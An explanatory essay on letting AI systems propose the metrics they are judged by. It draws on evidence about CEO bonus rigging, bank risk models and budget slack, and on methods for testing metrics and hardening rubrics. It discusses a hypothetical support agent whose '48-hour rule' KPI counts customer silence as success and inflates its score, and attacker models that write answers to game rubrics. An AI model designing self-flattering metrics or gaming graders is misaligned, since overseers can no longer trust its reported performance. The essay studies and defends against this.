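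An approval process for new metrics would therefore do little about auto-induced shift, because the metric may never change. Conversely, hiding long-term effects from a recommender would not stop another AI system from proposing a flawed KPI.

The two can still occur in one organization. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents at YouTube that rewrite parts of the recommender, including the reward that its ranking model learns to maximize. One agent searches user logs for signals that might predict long-term satisfaction, proposes a new reward and tests it on recorded data. Another chooses which candidates to try on live traffic. People supply the initial research idea and review the results.

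The agents' designers recognized that a new reward can't be judged by how well a model predicts it. A reward based only on clicks would give a lower prediction error than one that also includes satisfaction, because clicks are easier to predict. The system therefore scores each proposed reward by other measures, such as how well the model's rankings match the videos people watch for a long time. Live trials then use what the company calls "north star" metrics, which the agents do not choose.

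In one case, an agent multiplied the existing reward by a new factor for whether a user was actively engaging with the site. In a live trial, this raised the main metric for YouTube as a whole by 0.05% (95% confidence interval 0.02% to 0.08%) and the metric for the part of the site being tested by 0.17%. Those are small percentages of a very large number. Wang and colleagues report that, on average, the agents' improvements beat most of the team's manual ones.

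Such redesigns may still be unusual. *AutoRSE* (2026) evaluated AI agents that improve recommenders and found that the agents mostly make engineering refinements and rarely change the core algorithm. Ideas from human experts and recent research produced much larger gains than the agents' own.

YouTube's arrangement protects against an agent that writes a reward to make its own results look good, because the agent's proposal has to improve a metric that the agent did not write. It gives less protection against auto-induced shift, because the north star metrics still depend on users' behaviour. A reward that gradually made people want more of what YouTube can easily supply could improve those metrics too.

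## People and firms that set their own measures: field evidence

Companies asked people to propose metrics for their own work long before they asked AI systems to propose metrics. Chief executives influence the terms of their bonuses, large banks estimate the risks that determine how much capital they need, and managers propose their own budget targets. These people and firms usually know more about their work than their supervisors do, so their advice is valuable but hard to check.

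### Chief executives and the weights in their bonuses

A chief executive's incentive pay often depends on more than one measure, such as shareholder returns and return on assets. Morse, Nanda and Seru (2011) argue in *Are Incentive Contracts Rigged by Powerful CEOs?* that some powerful chief executives get their boards to put more weight on the measures that turned out well.

Suppose a board plans to weight the two returns equally. At the end of the year, the return to shareholders is 1 standard deviation above average and the return on assets is 0.5 below, so the executive would score 0.25. If the board then puts 70% of the weight on the return to shareholders, the score rises to 0.55. Both returns are correct, and the score rises because the board chose the new weights after seeing the results. The 20 accurate metrics in the earlier example allowed the same kind of late choice, but here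 a board has to agree to it.

Outsiders rarely see the planned weights, so Morse and colleagues looked for the shift in what companies paid. In simplified form, let s and r be the two returns, and suppose the board moves a share δ of the total weight to the better one. The score becomes

(1 − δ)(0.5s + 0.5r) + δ · max(s, r).

In the example, δ is 0.4. If boards do this more for powerful executives, those executives' pay should rise more steeply with the better of the two returns, even after the analysis accounts for each return separately. Morse and colleagues found this pattern in data on US companies from 1992 to 2003.

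They estimate that rigging accounts for at least 10% of the extra pay executives receive for better results, and a smaller share of their total pay. If better results raised an executive's pay by $1 million, at least $100,000 of the increase would come from the shifted weights. Companies whose rigging was one standard deviation above average later lost 4.8% of their value and 7.5% of their operating return on assets.

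Wan (2014), in *Incentive Contracts are not Rigged by Powerful CEOs*, objects that almost all companies adjust their contracts afterwards, whether or not the executive is powerful. A board may have good reasons to do so. For example, it might be fair to give profit less weight if a currency crisis wiped out the year's profit. The original analysis had no separate term for the average adjustment, so it attributed the whole effect to power. When Wan added one, the extra adjustment for powerful executives fell by 55% and was no longer statistically significant. The results also depended on how industry averages and extreme values were treated. Wan also argues that newly hired executives, who often receive large one-time packages, should be excluded from the test because they could not have rigged a contract set before they arrived.

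In their reply, *Compensation Rigging by Powerful CEOs*, Morse, Nanda and Seru (2014) argue that adjustments made in the shareholders' interest would not reduce the company's value. They also dispute Wan's measures, in which accounting returns are 14 percentage points higher than stock returns. With that gap, the accounting return is usually the better of the two, so there is seldom a reason to switch the weight between them, and a few unusual companies determine the estimate. They concede that their first paper could have offered more evidence from comparisons between companies, and present new comparisons that they say strengthen their conclusion.

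The dispute is mostly about whether powerful executives cause the adjustments and whether they hurt shareholders. The later fall in value doesn't settle it, since a board that already expects bad years might loosen a contract to keep its chief executive. Wan's result doesn't either, because an effect can lose statistical significance and still be real.

A board's discretion can also reward good work that a formula misses. *Do CEOs deserve their raises?* reports that investing in companies that had raised the chief executive's salary, while betting against companies that had left it unchanged, earned abnormal returns of 2% to 4% a year. The finding concerns salaries, not bonus weights, but it counts against the idea that executives always corrupt the reviews they take part in.

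Morse and colleagues want companies to disclose the terms of incentive contracts in advance. This would help regardless of who is right about the role of executives' power. Shareholders who knew the planned weights could see a later change and ask the board to explain it. At present, even if the statistics are right, nobody can tell from them which executives benefited.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

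A bank's capital is roughly the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Regulators judge it by the ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets. If the required ratio is 8%, a €100 loan with a risk weight of 100% counts as €100, and the bank needs €8 of capital for it. With a risk weight of 50%, the loan counts as €50, and the bank needs €4.

Regulators originally fixed the risk weights for broad categories of loan. Every loan in a category needed the same capital, which gave banks a reason to choose the riskier ones, since those paid more interest. The Basel II agreement, which took effect in 2007, let banks design an important part of the metric they were judged by. They could use their own models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default within a year, and a formula set by regulators turned the estimate into a risk weight. Supervisors had to approve each model, the bank had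 to have used it internally for at least three years, and it had to validate the model every year.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, used German loan records to check the accuracy of banks' risk estimates. They found that banks systematically underreported risk, and did so more when they gained more from it. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in the data adopted the model-based approach, but they accounted for about half of the loans.

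Supervisors approved the models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a bank's estimates affected its capital requirement for some loans but not yet for others. A company might borrow from two such banks, one with approval for that portfolio and one still waiting. Both had to estimate the company's chance of default, and only the consequences of the estimate differed, as in Africa and Ting's experiment on self-grading. In the 2021 version of the study, Behn and colleagues report that the estimates were 22% to 29% lower when they affected the capital requirement. For a typical loan, this reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

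A recession can't easily explain the banks' result, because it would have affected both kinds of loan. Worse data probably don't explain it either, since banks had to start with models that performed well. The banks also charged similar or higher interest on the loans they reported as safer, which suggests they knew about the risk.

In the 2016 version, Behn and colleagues found that the estimates fell short of actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, which was more than the median estimate of around 0.4%. In the 2021 version, they roughly calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

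Underreporting was greatest for borrowers with low estimated risk, where a small reduction in the estimate saves the most capital. It was also greater at banks that were short of capital, at banks that mostly made loans, and under an advanced version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs. It was smaller for borrowers with an outside credit rating. Only 0.1% of the borrowing companies had one, so the evidence is thin, but it fits the idea that banks are more careful when supervisors can compare their estimates with something.

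Behn and colleagues found that when a bank moved an existing loan to the new rules, its estimate didn't change significantly. But estimates for loans made in the year after the reform missed the 2009 default rate by about 0.8 percentage points more than estimates for loans made in the year before it, and the 2010 rate by about 1 point more. They don't accuse the banks of fraud, and this could happen without anyone altering a number. A bank can lend more to companies that its model rates as safer than they are, and loan officers have less reason to record bad news that only they know. The model then becomes less accurate because the bank has started to benefit from the model's errors. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law.

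### Which models do banks choose?

Banks' models of trading losses are a more direct example of how a choice among accepted methods lowers reported risk. Mariathasan, Merrouche and Sizova, in *Strategic Risk-Modelling by Banks*, collected public reports from 17 large banks in the United States, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2019. These banks report value at risk, which here means the loss they should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Regulators let each bank choose how to do several parts of the calculation.

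| Conservative choice | Alternative | Increase in reported risk |
|---|---|---:|
| Simulate many random scenarios | Rely on other methods, such as replaying past markets | 10% |
| Scale up a one-day loss to ten days | Estimate the ten-day loss directly | 13% |
| Use more than one year of past data | Use the required minimum | 50% |

Banks with little equity, which have the most reason to want a low figure, were on average 30% less likely to make the conservative choices. The percentages in the table are uncertain because there are only 17 banks and they rarely change some of these methods. Other features of the banks may therefore explain part of the difference.

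Regulators do compare the estimates with outcomes. A bank faces a higher capital requirement if its losses exceed its value at risk five or more times in a year, compared with the two and a half or so expected from an accurate model. This test reliably catches only large errors. If losses exceed a model's estimate twice as often as they should, and each of the year's 250 trading days is independent, the bank still has about a 44% chance of avoiding the higher requirement that year.

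Almost any model passes in calm markets. An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter, but the 17 banks averaged about 0.1 from 2002 to 2006 and about 1.1 from 2007 to 2010. A lax model could therefore let a bank hold less capital for years and fail only in a crisis, when the bank needs that capital.

Having to get supervisors' approval may restrain banks more than this test does, though the evidence is indirect. Mariathasan and colleagues identified 252 model changes that needed and got approval, about 60% of which lowered capital requirements. Banks with little equity got approval for stricter models less often than other banks, but they didn't get approval for looser ones more often. If they applied for looser models more often, supervisors must have rejected more of their applications. The data contain only approved changes, so nobody can check whether these banks applied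 more often.

Where there were more supervisors per bank, banks chose similar models whether they had more or less equity, and these models tended to be stricter. But similar models also miss the same risks, so a single error can affect many banks at once.

### A floor that the bank does not design

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, tested the models by asking 32 banks to assess the same hypothetical loans. Differences between the banks' answers would have moved some banks' capital ratios as much as two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark (Arnal and Lannoo 2026, *Do Not Blame Basel*). For 22 of the banks, the ratio would have stayed within one point of the benchmark.

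The European Central Bank later spent five years reviewing banks' models. It made more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or 12% for the models it reviewed. Substantial differences between banks remained afterward.

The Committee's broader answer, agreed in 2017, is the output floor. Banks may still use their own models, but their risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what a standard formula gives:

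risk-weighted assets = max(bank's own figure, 0.725 × standard figure).

In the Committee's example, the bank's own figure is 76 and the standard figure is 140. The floor is 101.5, so the bank must use that instead of its own figure. At a capital ratio of 8%, its required capital rises from 6.08 to 8.12, still less than the 11.2 that the standard formula alone would require.

The floor also removes this bank's incentive to lower its own figure from 76 to 60. But a bank with the same standard figure and an honest figure of 120 can still save capital by reporting a lower figure, down to 101.5. The floor limits how much capital a bank can save with a favourable model, but it doesn't make the model more accurate.

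The floor also has drawbacks. A bank with unusually safe loans may have to hold more capital than its risks justify. And where the floor applies, the old incentive returns in part. The bank can't change the standard formula, but it can choose riskier loans within a standard category, and these add no more to the floor than safer ones.

The European Union is phasing the floor in gradually. Applied to the Committee's example, its timetable looks like this:

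| Year | Floor as share of standard figure | Risk-weighted assets the bank must use | Capital at 8% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 | 50% | 76 | 6.08 |
| 2026 | 55% | 77 | 6.16 |
| 2027 | 60% | 84 | 6.72 |
| 2028 | 65% | 91 | 7.28 |
| 2029 | 70% | 98 | 7.84 |
| From 2030 | 72.5% | 101.5 | 8.12 |

The floor had no effect on this bank in 2025 and raises its figure by only about 1% in 2026, so it is too early to say how well the rule works in practice. Temporary relief for certain loans will continue until 2032 or possibly 2036.

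Banks are already pressing for changes. In 2026 the European Commission consulted on, among other things, whether to raise or lower the 72.5%. The European Banking Federation, which represents the industry, wants the EU to extend the temporary relief and make the percentage more sensitive to risk. The French regulator wants permanent changes, while supervisors in Finland and the Netherlands resist further relief (Wilkes, 2026, *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU’s output floor*). Of the options compared in *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026), making the temporary relief permanent would give banks the biggest cut by 2033. The European Banking Authority aims to advise on revisions before the end of the year (Wilkes, 2026, *EBA brainstorming ways to make capital rules competitive*).

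Adoption outside the EU is broad, but its timing varies. Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026) describes uptake of the floor among the Committee's members as nearly complete. Britain published its final rules in January, and most of them take effect at the start of 2027.

In March 2026, US regulators instead proposed removing banks' own models from most calculations of credit and operational risk, where a floor would then have little effect. Banks would keep their models for trading risk, but in some cases a bank could use the standard figure when it is lower than its own. The standard formula would then cap the bank's figure, and the bank would benefit from having two measures to choose between. In May, Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the proposal had no deadline.

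Arnal and Lannoo, who want to keep the EU's floor, warn that a series of small exceptions could erode it even if each looked reasonable by itself. This risk limits the floor's value as an outside check, because banks that can't change the formula themselves can still lobby the people who can.

### Managers who propose their own targets

Many companies ask managers to help set their own budget targets. A manager who expects to sell 100 units and earns a bonus for beating the target has a reason to propose 80. Accountants call the difference slack. *Participative Budgeting* (Young, 1985) reports a laboratory experiment in which people built slack into their own production targets, and more risk-averse people built in more.

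A different bonus scheme can reduce the incentive to propose a low target. Weitzman's *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976) analyses one that rewards a higher target as well as higher output. Suppose a manager earns €2 for each unit in the target and €1 for each unit above it, but loses €3 for each unit short of it. A manager who will sell 100 units earns €200 by proposing a target of 100. Proposing 80 earns €180 (€160 plus €20), and proposing 120 also earns €180 (€240 minus €60).

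The scheme also works when the manager is unsure of future sales. Let F be the probability of falling short of the target. Raising the target by one unit adds €2 to the bonus, but costs €1 if sales exceed the target and €3 if they fall short. The manager stops raising it when 2 = 1 · (1 − F) + 3F, or F = 0.5, an even chance of meeting the target. This assumes that the manager cares only about the average bonus and that the company won't use an honest answer to demand more next year.

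Chow, Cooper and Waller (1988), in another paper titled *Participative Budgeting*, tested a truth-inducing scheme of this kind. When superiors didn't know how much the participants could produce, the scheme led to less slack than an ordinary bonus did. But such a scheme depends on someone else counting the units. It doesn't protect against a manager who can also redefine what counts as a sale. The support agent made that kind of change when it proposed the 48-hour rule.

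People who could profit from misreporting don't always do so. In *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, Evans, Hannan and colleagues (2001) gave participants private knowledge of a production cost and let them request a budget from headquarters and keep whatever they didn't need. Participants would have earned the most by exaggerating the cost as much as possible, but many gave up money to report it honestly or exaggerate it only partly. They generally didn't lie more when lying paid more.

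Managers' proposals can be useful even when they are biased, because headquarters often knows little about each branch. Suppose three branches can handle 60, 100 and 140 orders a week. Headquarters knows only the average and gives each a target of 100, which is wrong by 40, 0 and 40, or about 27 on average. If the managers favour themselves by setting their own targets 10% too low, the targets are 54, 90 and 126, which are wrong by only 10 on average.

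Workers can also help design a measure. Groen, Wouters and Wilderom (2012), in *Why do employees take more initiatives to improve their performance after co-developing performance measures?*, studied a beverage manufacturer that developed new measures with its maintenance technicians. The technicians afterwards took more initiative to improve their work. The study covers a single company, and people who help design a measure may work harder simply because they accept it.

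### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI system has some of the branch manager's advantages. For example, an AI support agent that reads every ticket may notice that customers return with the same problem under a new heading, which its managers would never see. Helping to set measures can also motivate people, but it probably doesn't motivate an AI system, so the case for consulting one depends on what it knows.

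Bank regulators also know that errors will probably understate risk, because banks want low estimates. A minimum therefore catches the errors that matter most. It is less clear what an AI system would favour. It might have no preference about its score, or it might favour metrics that resemble ones its training rewarded, in ways nobody has thought to limit. A company still knows which errors would make the system look better, and could copy the floor with a cap that, for example, credits the new KPI with at most 10 points more than the old one. The agent would then score 72% under the 48-hour rule instead of 81%. But the cap would also deny credit for a larger improvement that was real, just as the floor denies a bank full credit for very safe loans.

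The bank evidence applies to AI systems better than the executive evidence does in one respect. Executives who ask their board for different weights presumably know what they are doing, whereas the banks' estimates became less accurate even though the banks did not significantly revise their existing ones. An AI system could make that kind of error without intending to deceive anyone, particularly if a company keeps the versions that score best.

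The largest difference between banks and AI systems may be speed. The 252 approved model changes at 17 banks over 18 years average less than one per bank per year, and supervisors still needed years to review the models. An AI system could propose hundreds of metrics in a day. If a reviewer wrongly approves 2% of flawed proposals and each decision is independent, the chance that at least one of 100 flawed proposals gets through is 87%. Supervisors are also already separate from the banks they supervise, while a company would have to create that separation for its AI systems.

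A company can test an AI system in ways it can't test an executive. It can give copies of the same system the same records, tell some that the resulting metric will grade their own work and others that it will grade someone else's, and compare the proposals. Behn and colleagues had to wait for a banking reform to produce a comparison like that, and it took years of defaults to show how wrong the banks' estimates were. The company could repeat its comparison whenever it changed the model, although the system might behave differently if it recognized the test.

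## Testing a proposed metric before adopting it

Besides testing the system that proposed a metric, a company can test the metric itself by using it to score past changes whose effects the company now knows. Online businesses have the best records for this because they constantly run A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives some users the existing product and others a changed version, then compares the two groups. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, report that only a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve. If designers misjudge their own features that often, a company also needs to test metrics that sound sensible.

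### A search fault that raised revenue

In one experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, a bug gave users very poor results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%. Bing measured its progress by its share of searches and its revenue, so the bug was a success by those measures. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again and clicked on more ads, because the ads had become more useful relative to the results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses its customers.

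The case shows why correlation is not enough to justify a metric. People who like a search engine probably use it more, so satisfied users may well make more queries than dissatisfied ones. But that correlation doesn't show how the number of queries changes when the company makes the results better or worse.

Kohavi and colleagues found the problem by splitting the metric into its parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session.

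A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. An experiment fixes the number of users in each group, so a change can affect only sessions per user and queries per session. Satisfied people should come back for more sessions but need fewer queries in each. Suppose a fault reduces sessions per user from 10 to 9.5 and raises queries per session from 2 to 2.4. Queries per user then rise 14%, from 20 to 22.8, even though people are using the search engine less often.

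They recommended sessions per user as the key metric. Simply minimizing queries per session would not have worked, because a low number can also mean that people gave up, as silence can under the support agent's 48-hour rule. Bing's combined criterion now weighs revenue against sessions per user and other measures of user experience, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook by Kohavi, Tang and Xu.

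### How to test a metric on past experiments

*Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes a system that Bing later built for testing new metrics. The system starts with a collection of past experiments. One of Bing's collections was a random sample of recent experiments, which represented the changes the company usually made. Staff first removed experiments that had too few affected users, errors in their setup, or implausible results, such as a doubling of revenue. Such a filter has to be loose enough to keep cases like the search fault, which are the most useful for exposing a bad metric.

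The next step is to establish whether each change was good or bad. For a second, hand-picked set of experiments, Bing's experts reviewed each one with the person who had run it, using user studies and feedback as well as the existing metrics. Launch decisions were a poor guide because Bing ran some experiments only to learn from them and launched some technical changes that users never noticed. The experts did not rely on the existing metrics alone, because a new metric would then score well only by agreeing with the ones it was supposed to improve on.

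Some effects take months to appear. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that Facebook keeps a holdout group of users who receive none of its experimental changes, which lets it measure the combined effect of those changes over a longer period.

The company then computes the new metric from the stored data of each experiment. Bing would have needed about 100 hours to do this for 100 experiments from its raw logs, but storing intermediate results cut the time to about five hours. Even staff without technical training could test an idea. The same time savings would help a company whose AI system proposes hundreds of metrics.

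Finally, analysts compare the metric with the known results. *Data-Driven Metric Development for Online Controlled Experiments* (Shi, 2016) emphasizes direction and sensitivity. A metric has the right direction if it rises when a change serves the underlying goal and falls when a change harms it. It is sensitive if an experiment of ordinary size can distinguish its movement from chance.

*Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (2023) turns these into numbers. Sensitivity is the share of experiments in which the metric shows a statistically significant change. The proxy score also takes direction into account:

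proxy score = (right calls − wrong calls) / experiments with a significant long-term result.

An experiment counts as a right call if the metric and the long-term result both change significantly in the same direction, and as a wrong call if they change in opposite directions. A perfect score is 1, and a metric that never moves scores 0.

### Ten trials of a support agent

Suppose the support company has tested ten changes to its agent and knows whether each made customers more or less likely to renew their contracts a year later. It compares the 48-hour rule with a phone survey that asks a random sample of customers whether the agent solved their problem.

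| Change tested | Renewals after a year | 48-hour rule | Phone survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer refund instructions | Up | Up | Up |
| Faster replies | Up | Up | Unclear |
| Corrected billing answers | Up | Up | Up |
| Step-by-step guides | Up | Up | Up |
| Asking whether the answer helped | Up | Down | Up |
| Outdated answers, by mistake | Down | Down | Down |
| Hidden link to human staff | Down | Up | Down |
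| Longer contact form | Down | Up | Unclear |
| New greeting | Unclear | Up | Unclear |
| New colours | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The 48-hour rule moves clearly in nine of the ten trials, so its sensitivity is 90%, compared with 60% for the phone survey. But renewals changed clearly in only eight trials. In those, the rule is right five times and wrong three times, for a proxy score of (5 − 3)/8, or 0.25. The phone survey is right six times and never wrong, for a score of 0.75. *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) reports a similar conflict in real experiments, where metrics that were more sensitive in the short term detected less of the long-term result.

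The ranking depends heavily on which trials the company happened to run. Without the trials in which it asked customers whether an answer helped, hid the link or lengthened the form, the 48-hour rule would have been correct in all five remaining trials and the phone survey in only four. The company would then have adopted the worse metric despite testing carefully.

Ten trials are also too few to establish much. A metric that points the right way only 70% of the time would still get six calls out of six right about 12% of the time. The risk of being misled by chance grows if an AI system proposes many metrics and the company keeps the best. A useless metric that moves at random in all eight trials with a clear result has a 1 in 256 chance of getting every one right. Among 100 such metrics with independent errors, there is a 32% chance that at least one gets all eight right. The company can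 guard against this by testing the chosen metric on trials that weren't used to select it, as long as the AI system hasn't seen them either.

### Google's long studies of ads

Google developed a metric by running experiments long enough to observe the later effects directly. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) asked whether the ads people see on Google's search page change how willing they are to click on ads later.

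A long A/B test alone couldn't measure how seeing more ads changes users' habits. If one group sees more ads, its clicks reflect both the extra ads and any change in habits, and the second effect is much smaller. So after the test, the researchers showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicks had to come from what the users had experienced before.

This method gives no result until the test ends, usually after about three months. To track the change as it developed, the researchers also showed the new ads each day to a new random group that had otherwise seen the usual ones. They compared these users with people who had been seeing the new ads all along. Both groups saw the same ads that day, so again they differed only in which ads they had seen before.

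*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports that people became more willing to click after seeing good ads and less willing after seeing bad ones. It identifies two signs of ad quality, the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it leads to. The researchers used short-term measures like these to predict the long-term effect of a change, and Google adopted the prediction as a criterion for judging experiments. Google also reduced the number of ads in mobile search by about 50% over two years. According to Hohnhold and colleagues, this was good for both users and the business, whereas a short test might have favoured more ads.

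The prediction has better support than most metrics, but the researchers had few cases to fit it to, because each took months to produce. Several cases were also tests of similar changes. If an analyst fits a model to some of these and checks it on others, the model will look more accurate than it is, so similar cases need to be kept together, either in the data used for fitting or in the data used for checking. The researchers also preferred simple models that people could understand.

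Google's model covers changes to the number and ranking of ads. Google found changes to the page's design much harder to predict. An AI system that used the model to choose a new page design would be relying on the metric where Google had the least evidence for it.

### Proxies in larger experiments

A proxy can agree well with a goal in past trials and still produce more errors as a company gathers more data. Chou (2026) demonstrates this with a simulation in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* and then applies the lesson at Netflix. "North star" is the industry's name for the metric closest to the underlying goal.

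In the simulation, the true effects of changes on the proxy and on the north star are imperfectly correlated (at 0.8, for example), so many changes raise the proxy without affecting the north star. Larger experiments detect these irrelevant gains more reliably. Suppose a company launches every change that produces a significant gain in the proxy. With Chou's settings, it would launch about 28% of the changes that do nothing for the north star if it tests on 1,000 users per group, and about 45% if it tests on 20,000. If it judged changes by the north star itself, the rate would stay at 5%.

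However, the north star is often too insensitive to use alone. Chou studied 15 experiments at Netflix with 50 variants, using clicks as the proxy and plays as the north star. About 60% of the variants had a significant effect on clicks, but only 25% had a significant effect on plays. Even in the largest experiments, deciding by clicks alone would have produced a larger expected gain in plays than deciding by plays alone.

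Chou's solution is a weighted average,

a × effect on clicks + (1 − a) × effect on plays,

where a depends on the size of the experiment. The best weight on clicks was 100% below about 2 million users per group, 52% at 5 million and about 10% at 25 million. This blend had the highest expected return at every size. A company could treat an AI-designed metric similarly, relying on it when direct evidence about the goal is weak and giving it less weight as that evidence accumulates.

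Shared noise could make clicks look like a better proxy for plays than they are. For example, if one group happens to include unusually active people, both its clicks and its plays will be high. To check for this, Chou split each experiment's users in half and compared the effect on clicks in one half with the effect on plays in the other. The relationship barely changed, so shared noise explained little of it.

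### What past trials leave out

Chou assumes that future experiments will resemble past ones, which is doubtful once a system starts working to raise the metric. People made the past changes for many reasons, such as fixing a fault or improving a design, and few were attempts to raise a metric that did not yet exist. Past trials therefore contain little of the behaviour that the new metric will reward. A metric that passes the test fits past trials, but the company still doesn't know how reliable it will be when a system is trying to raise it.

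The result in the support example depended on three trials that happened to reveal the rule's weaknesses. An agent that gains from silence could produce it in many other ways. The reward model in the EvoLM experiments had a similar problem. It was good at choosing between existing answers but much less useful for training.

*Powerful A/B-Testing Metrics and Where to Find Them* (2024) proposes using past experiments to measure how often a metric shows an effect that isn't there, misses a real one or gets the direction wrong. These error rates are useful, but they apply to the kinds of change the company has already tried, so more past data of the same kind won't show how the metric performs on new kinds.

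### Attacking a rubric before using it

An organization can also have someone try to exploit the metric before using it to judge outcomes. Researchers now do this with rubrics, because a language model can write bad answers designed to satisfy the criteria.

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. In one, the user demanded an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The documents contained no trials of prevention, so an honest answer would say that nobody could calculate the figure from them. A model-written rubric gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%". An attacking model gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer scored 36.

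The researchers tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 such questions. The attacker succeeded if its answer scored at least as high as the honest one while making a claim that the evidence didn't support. This happened on 8% to 26% of the questions, depending on which model had written the rubric. On 45 of the hardest questions, the attacker never succeeded against rubrics based on a careful statement of what an honest answer could claim, so the weakness lay in the generated criteria.

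The measured attack success rate also depended on the model that judged whether an answer had broken the rules. For one set of 45 rubrics, changing only how the researchers set up that check raised the rate from 33% to 76% with one setup and 67% with another. A company should therefore be wary of comparing attack success rates from different tests.

*ImpossibleRubrics* finds weaknesses, while two systems published in October 2026 also try to repair them. RubricArmor, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, present, alternates between attack and repair:

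1. An attacker writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A separate judge checks that the defect is real and makes the answer substantially worse.
3. A repair model revises the rubric to penalize the defect.
4. The system keeps the revision if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria survive.

One rubric checked only whether an answer named Paris as the capital of France, so it gave full marks to an answer that put Paris in Asia. The repaired rubric caught the mistake. The repair process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted revision.

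On nine sets of paired answers, RubricArmor's rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method and 70.1% for simply asking a model for a rubric. RubricArmor uses an attacker that writes real answers to exploit the rubric. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects, and to 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to exploit the rubric.

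The researchers also trained three small models on the rubrics and evaluated each on five measures. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of the 15 comparisons. It led on every measure that corrected for length or style, which is indirect evidence that the models weren't just learning to write longer answers. The researchers did not count how often the models exploited the rubrics during training.

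*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that combines this kind of attack with a test on example answers. The system drafts five rubrics and calculates, for each criterion, how much more often a strong model's answers pass than a weak model's. It selects the draft with the largest average difference. Then it looks for missing criteria, partly by writing deliberately bad answers, and removes criteria that favour the weak model or that evasive answers can satisfy.

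The researchers tested the results by ranking answers from eight models by Rubricon's rubrics and by experts' rubrics. The average rank correlation was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best alternative. The step that used deliberately bad answers produced the largest single gain in the first round, from 0.362 to 0.388. On held-out medical questions, scored by criteria that doctors had written, a model trained on Rubricon's rubrics also scored 4.5% higher than one trained on the alternative's.

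A correlation of 0.428 still leaves a lot of disagreement with the experts. Rubricon's selection step also treats the stronger model's answers as better, so it could keep a criterion that rewards a recurring flaw in strong models' answers. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that human experts always review the rubrics, and say it is unclear whether the criteria will still distinguish good answers from bad ones as models improve.

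RubricArmor has a related weakness. Its main experiments used one language model as the attacker, the judge of defects, the repairer and the reviewer, so a defect that this model cannot recognize could survive every round. A different attacker would help, preferably one at least as capable as the system that the metric will grade.

Reviewers should look at what a metric produces as well as its wording. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and asked models to identify the better version. On medical rubrics, one model chose correctly 40% of the time when it compared the rubrics themselves, but 91% when it compared answers written to satisfy each version. The judges in that test were models, but managers who approve a KPI after reading its definition may face the same difficulty.

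### Designing a metric that is harder to misuse

Manheim suggests five considerations for designing a metric. The last column of the table applies them to the support agent.

| Consideration | Reason for it | Support example |
|---|---|---|
| Make the goal coherent | No metric can capture a goal that people do not understand or agree on | Decide what counts as a solved problem |
| Think through causes | Rewarding something that does not produce the goal can break the link between them | Ask whether solving problems is what makes customers go silent |
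| Discuss conflicts and compromise | A metric that hides a disagreement may serve nobody's goal | Settle whether cheap support or good support comes first |
| Imagine how to game it | Designers can fix a weakness before anyone exploits it | List the ways to stop customers from replying |
| Monitor behaviour | People and systems change after a metric takes effect | Watch renewals and calls to human staff |

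Structured discussion takes too much time for minor metrics, and a designer who tries to prevent every way of gaming a metric may end up dictating how people work. For example, a school that measures teachers' classroom hours discourages lesson planning, but if it also sets planning hours, teachers can no longer use their own judgment about what their pupils need.

Manheim also discusses ways to make a metric harder to game. Secrecy is one, but it works poorly in a closed loop because the agent that wrote the metric already knows it. Random selection is more promising. Managers could ask the agent for ten metrics and randomly pick two after the work is done. Manheim warns that such methods can seem unfair to employees, but this is probably less of a concern with an AI system.

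Using several metrics helps only if they have different weaknesses. Manheim gives the example of a school that tests more subjects to get a fuller picture of learning. The extra tests achieve little if students cheat on all of them. Drawing two of the agent's ten metrics would likewise achieve little if all ten counted silence as success. An organization can also use the metric as a minimum standard instead of rewarding every further increase, so that there is less to gain from pushing it to extremes.

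### A trial under pressure

The company can also test how pursuing the new KPI affects customers by having the agent work to raise it for a random group while another group keeps the old arrangement. It would judge the trial by phoning silent customers in both groups, since the KPI can't be used to check its own accuracy. If the agent solved the problems of 70% of silent customers under the old arrangement, about 350 completed calls per group would give the company an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 60% at the usual 5% significance level.

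A short trial would still miss tricks that the agent learns later. In the medical training run with the weak judge, for example, a trial of 200 steps would have ended before performance on the outside test began to fall. So the company would need to keep phoning some customers after it adopts the KPI.

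## Deciding who may change a metric

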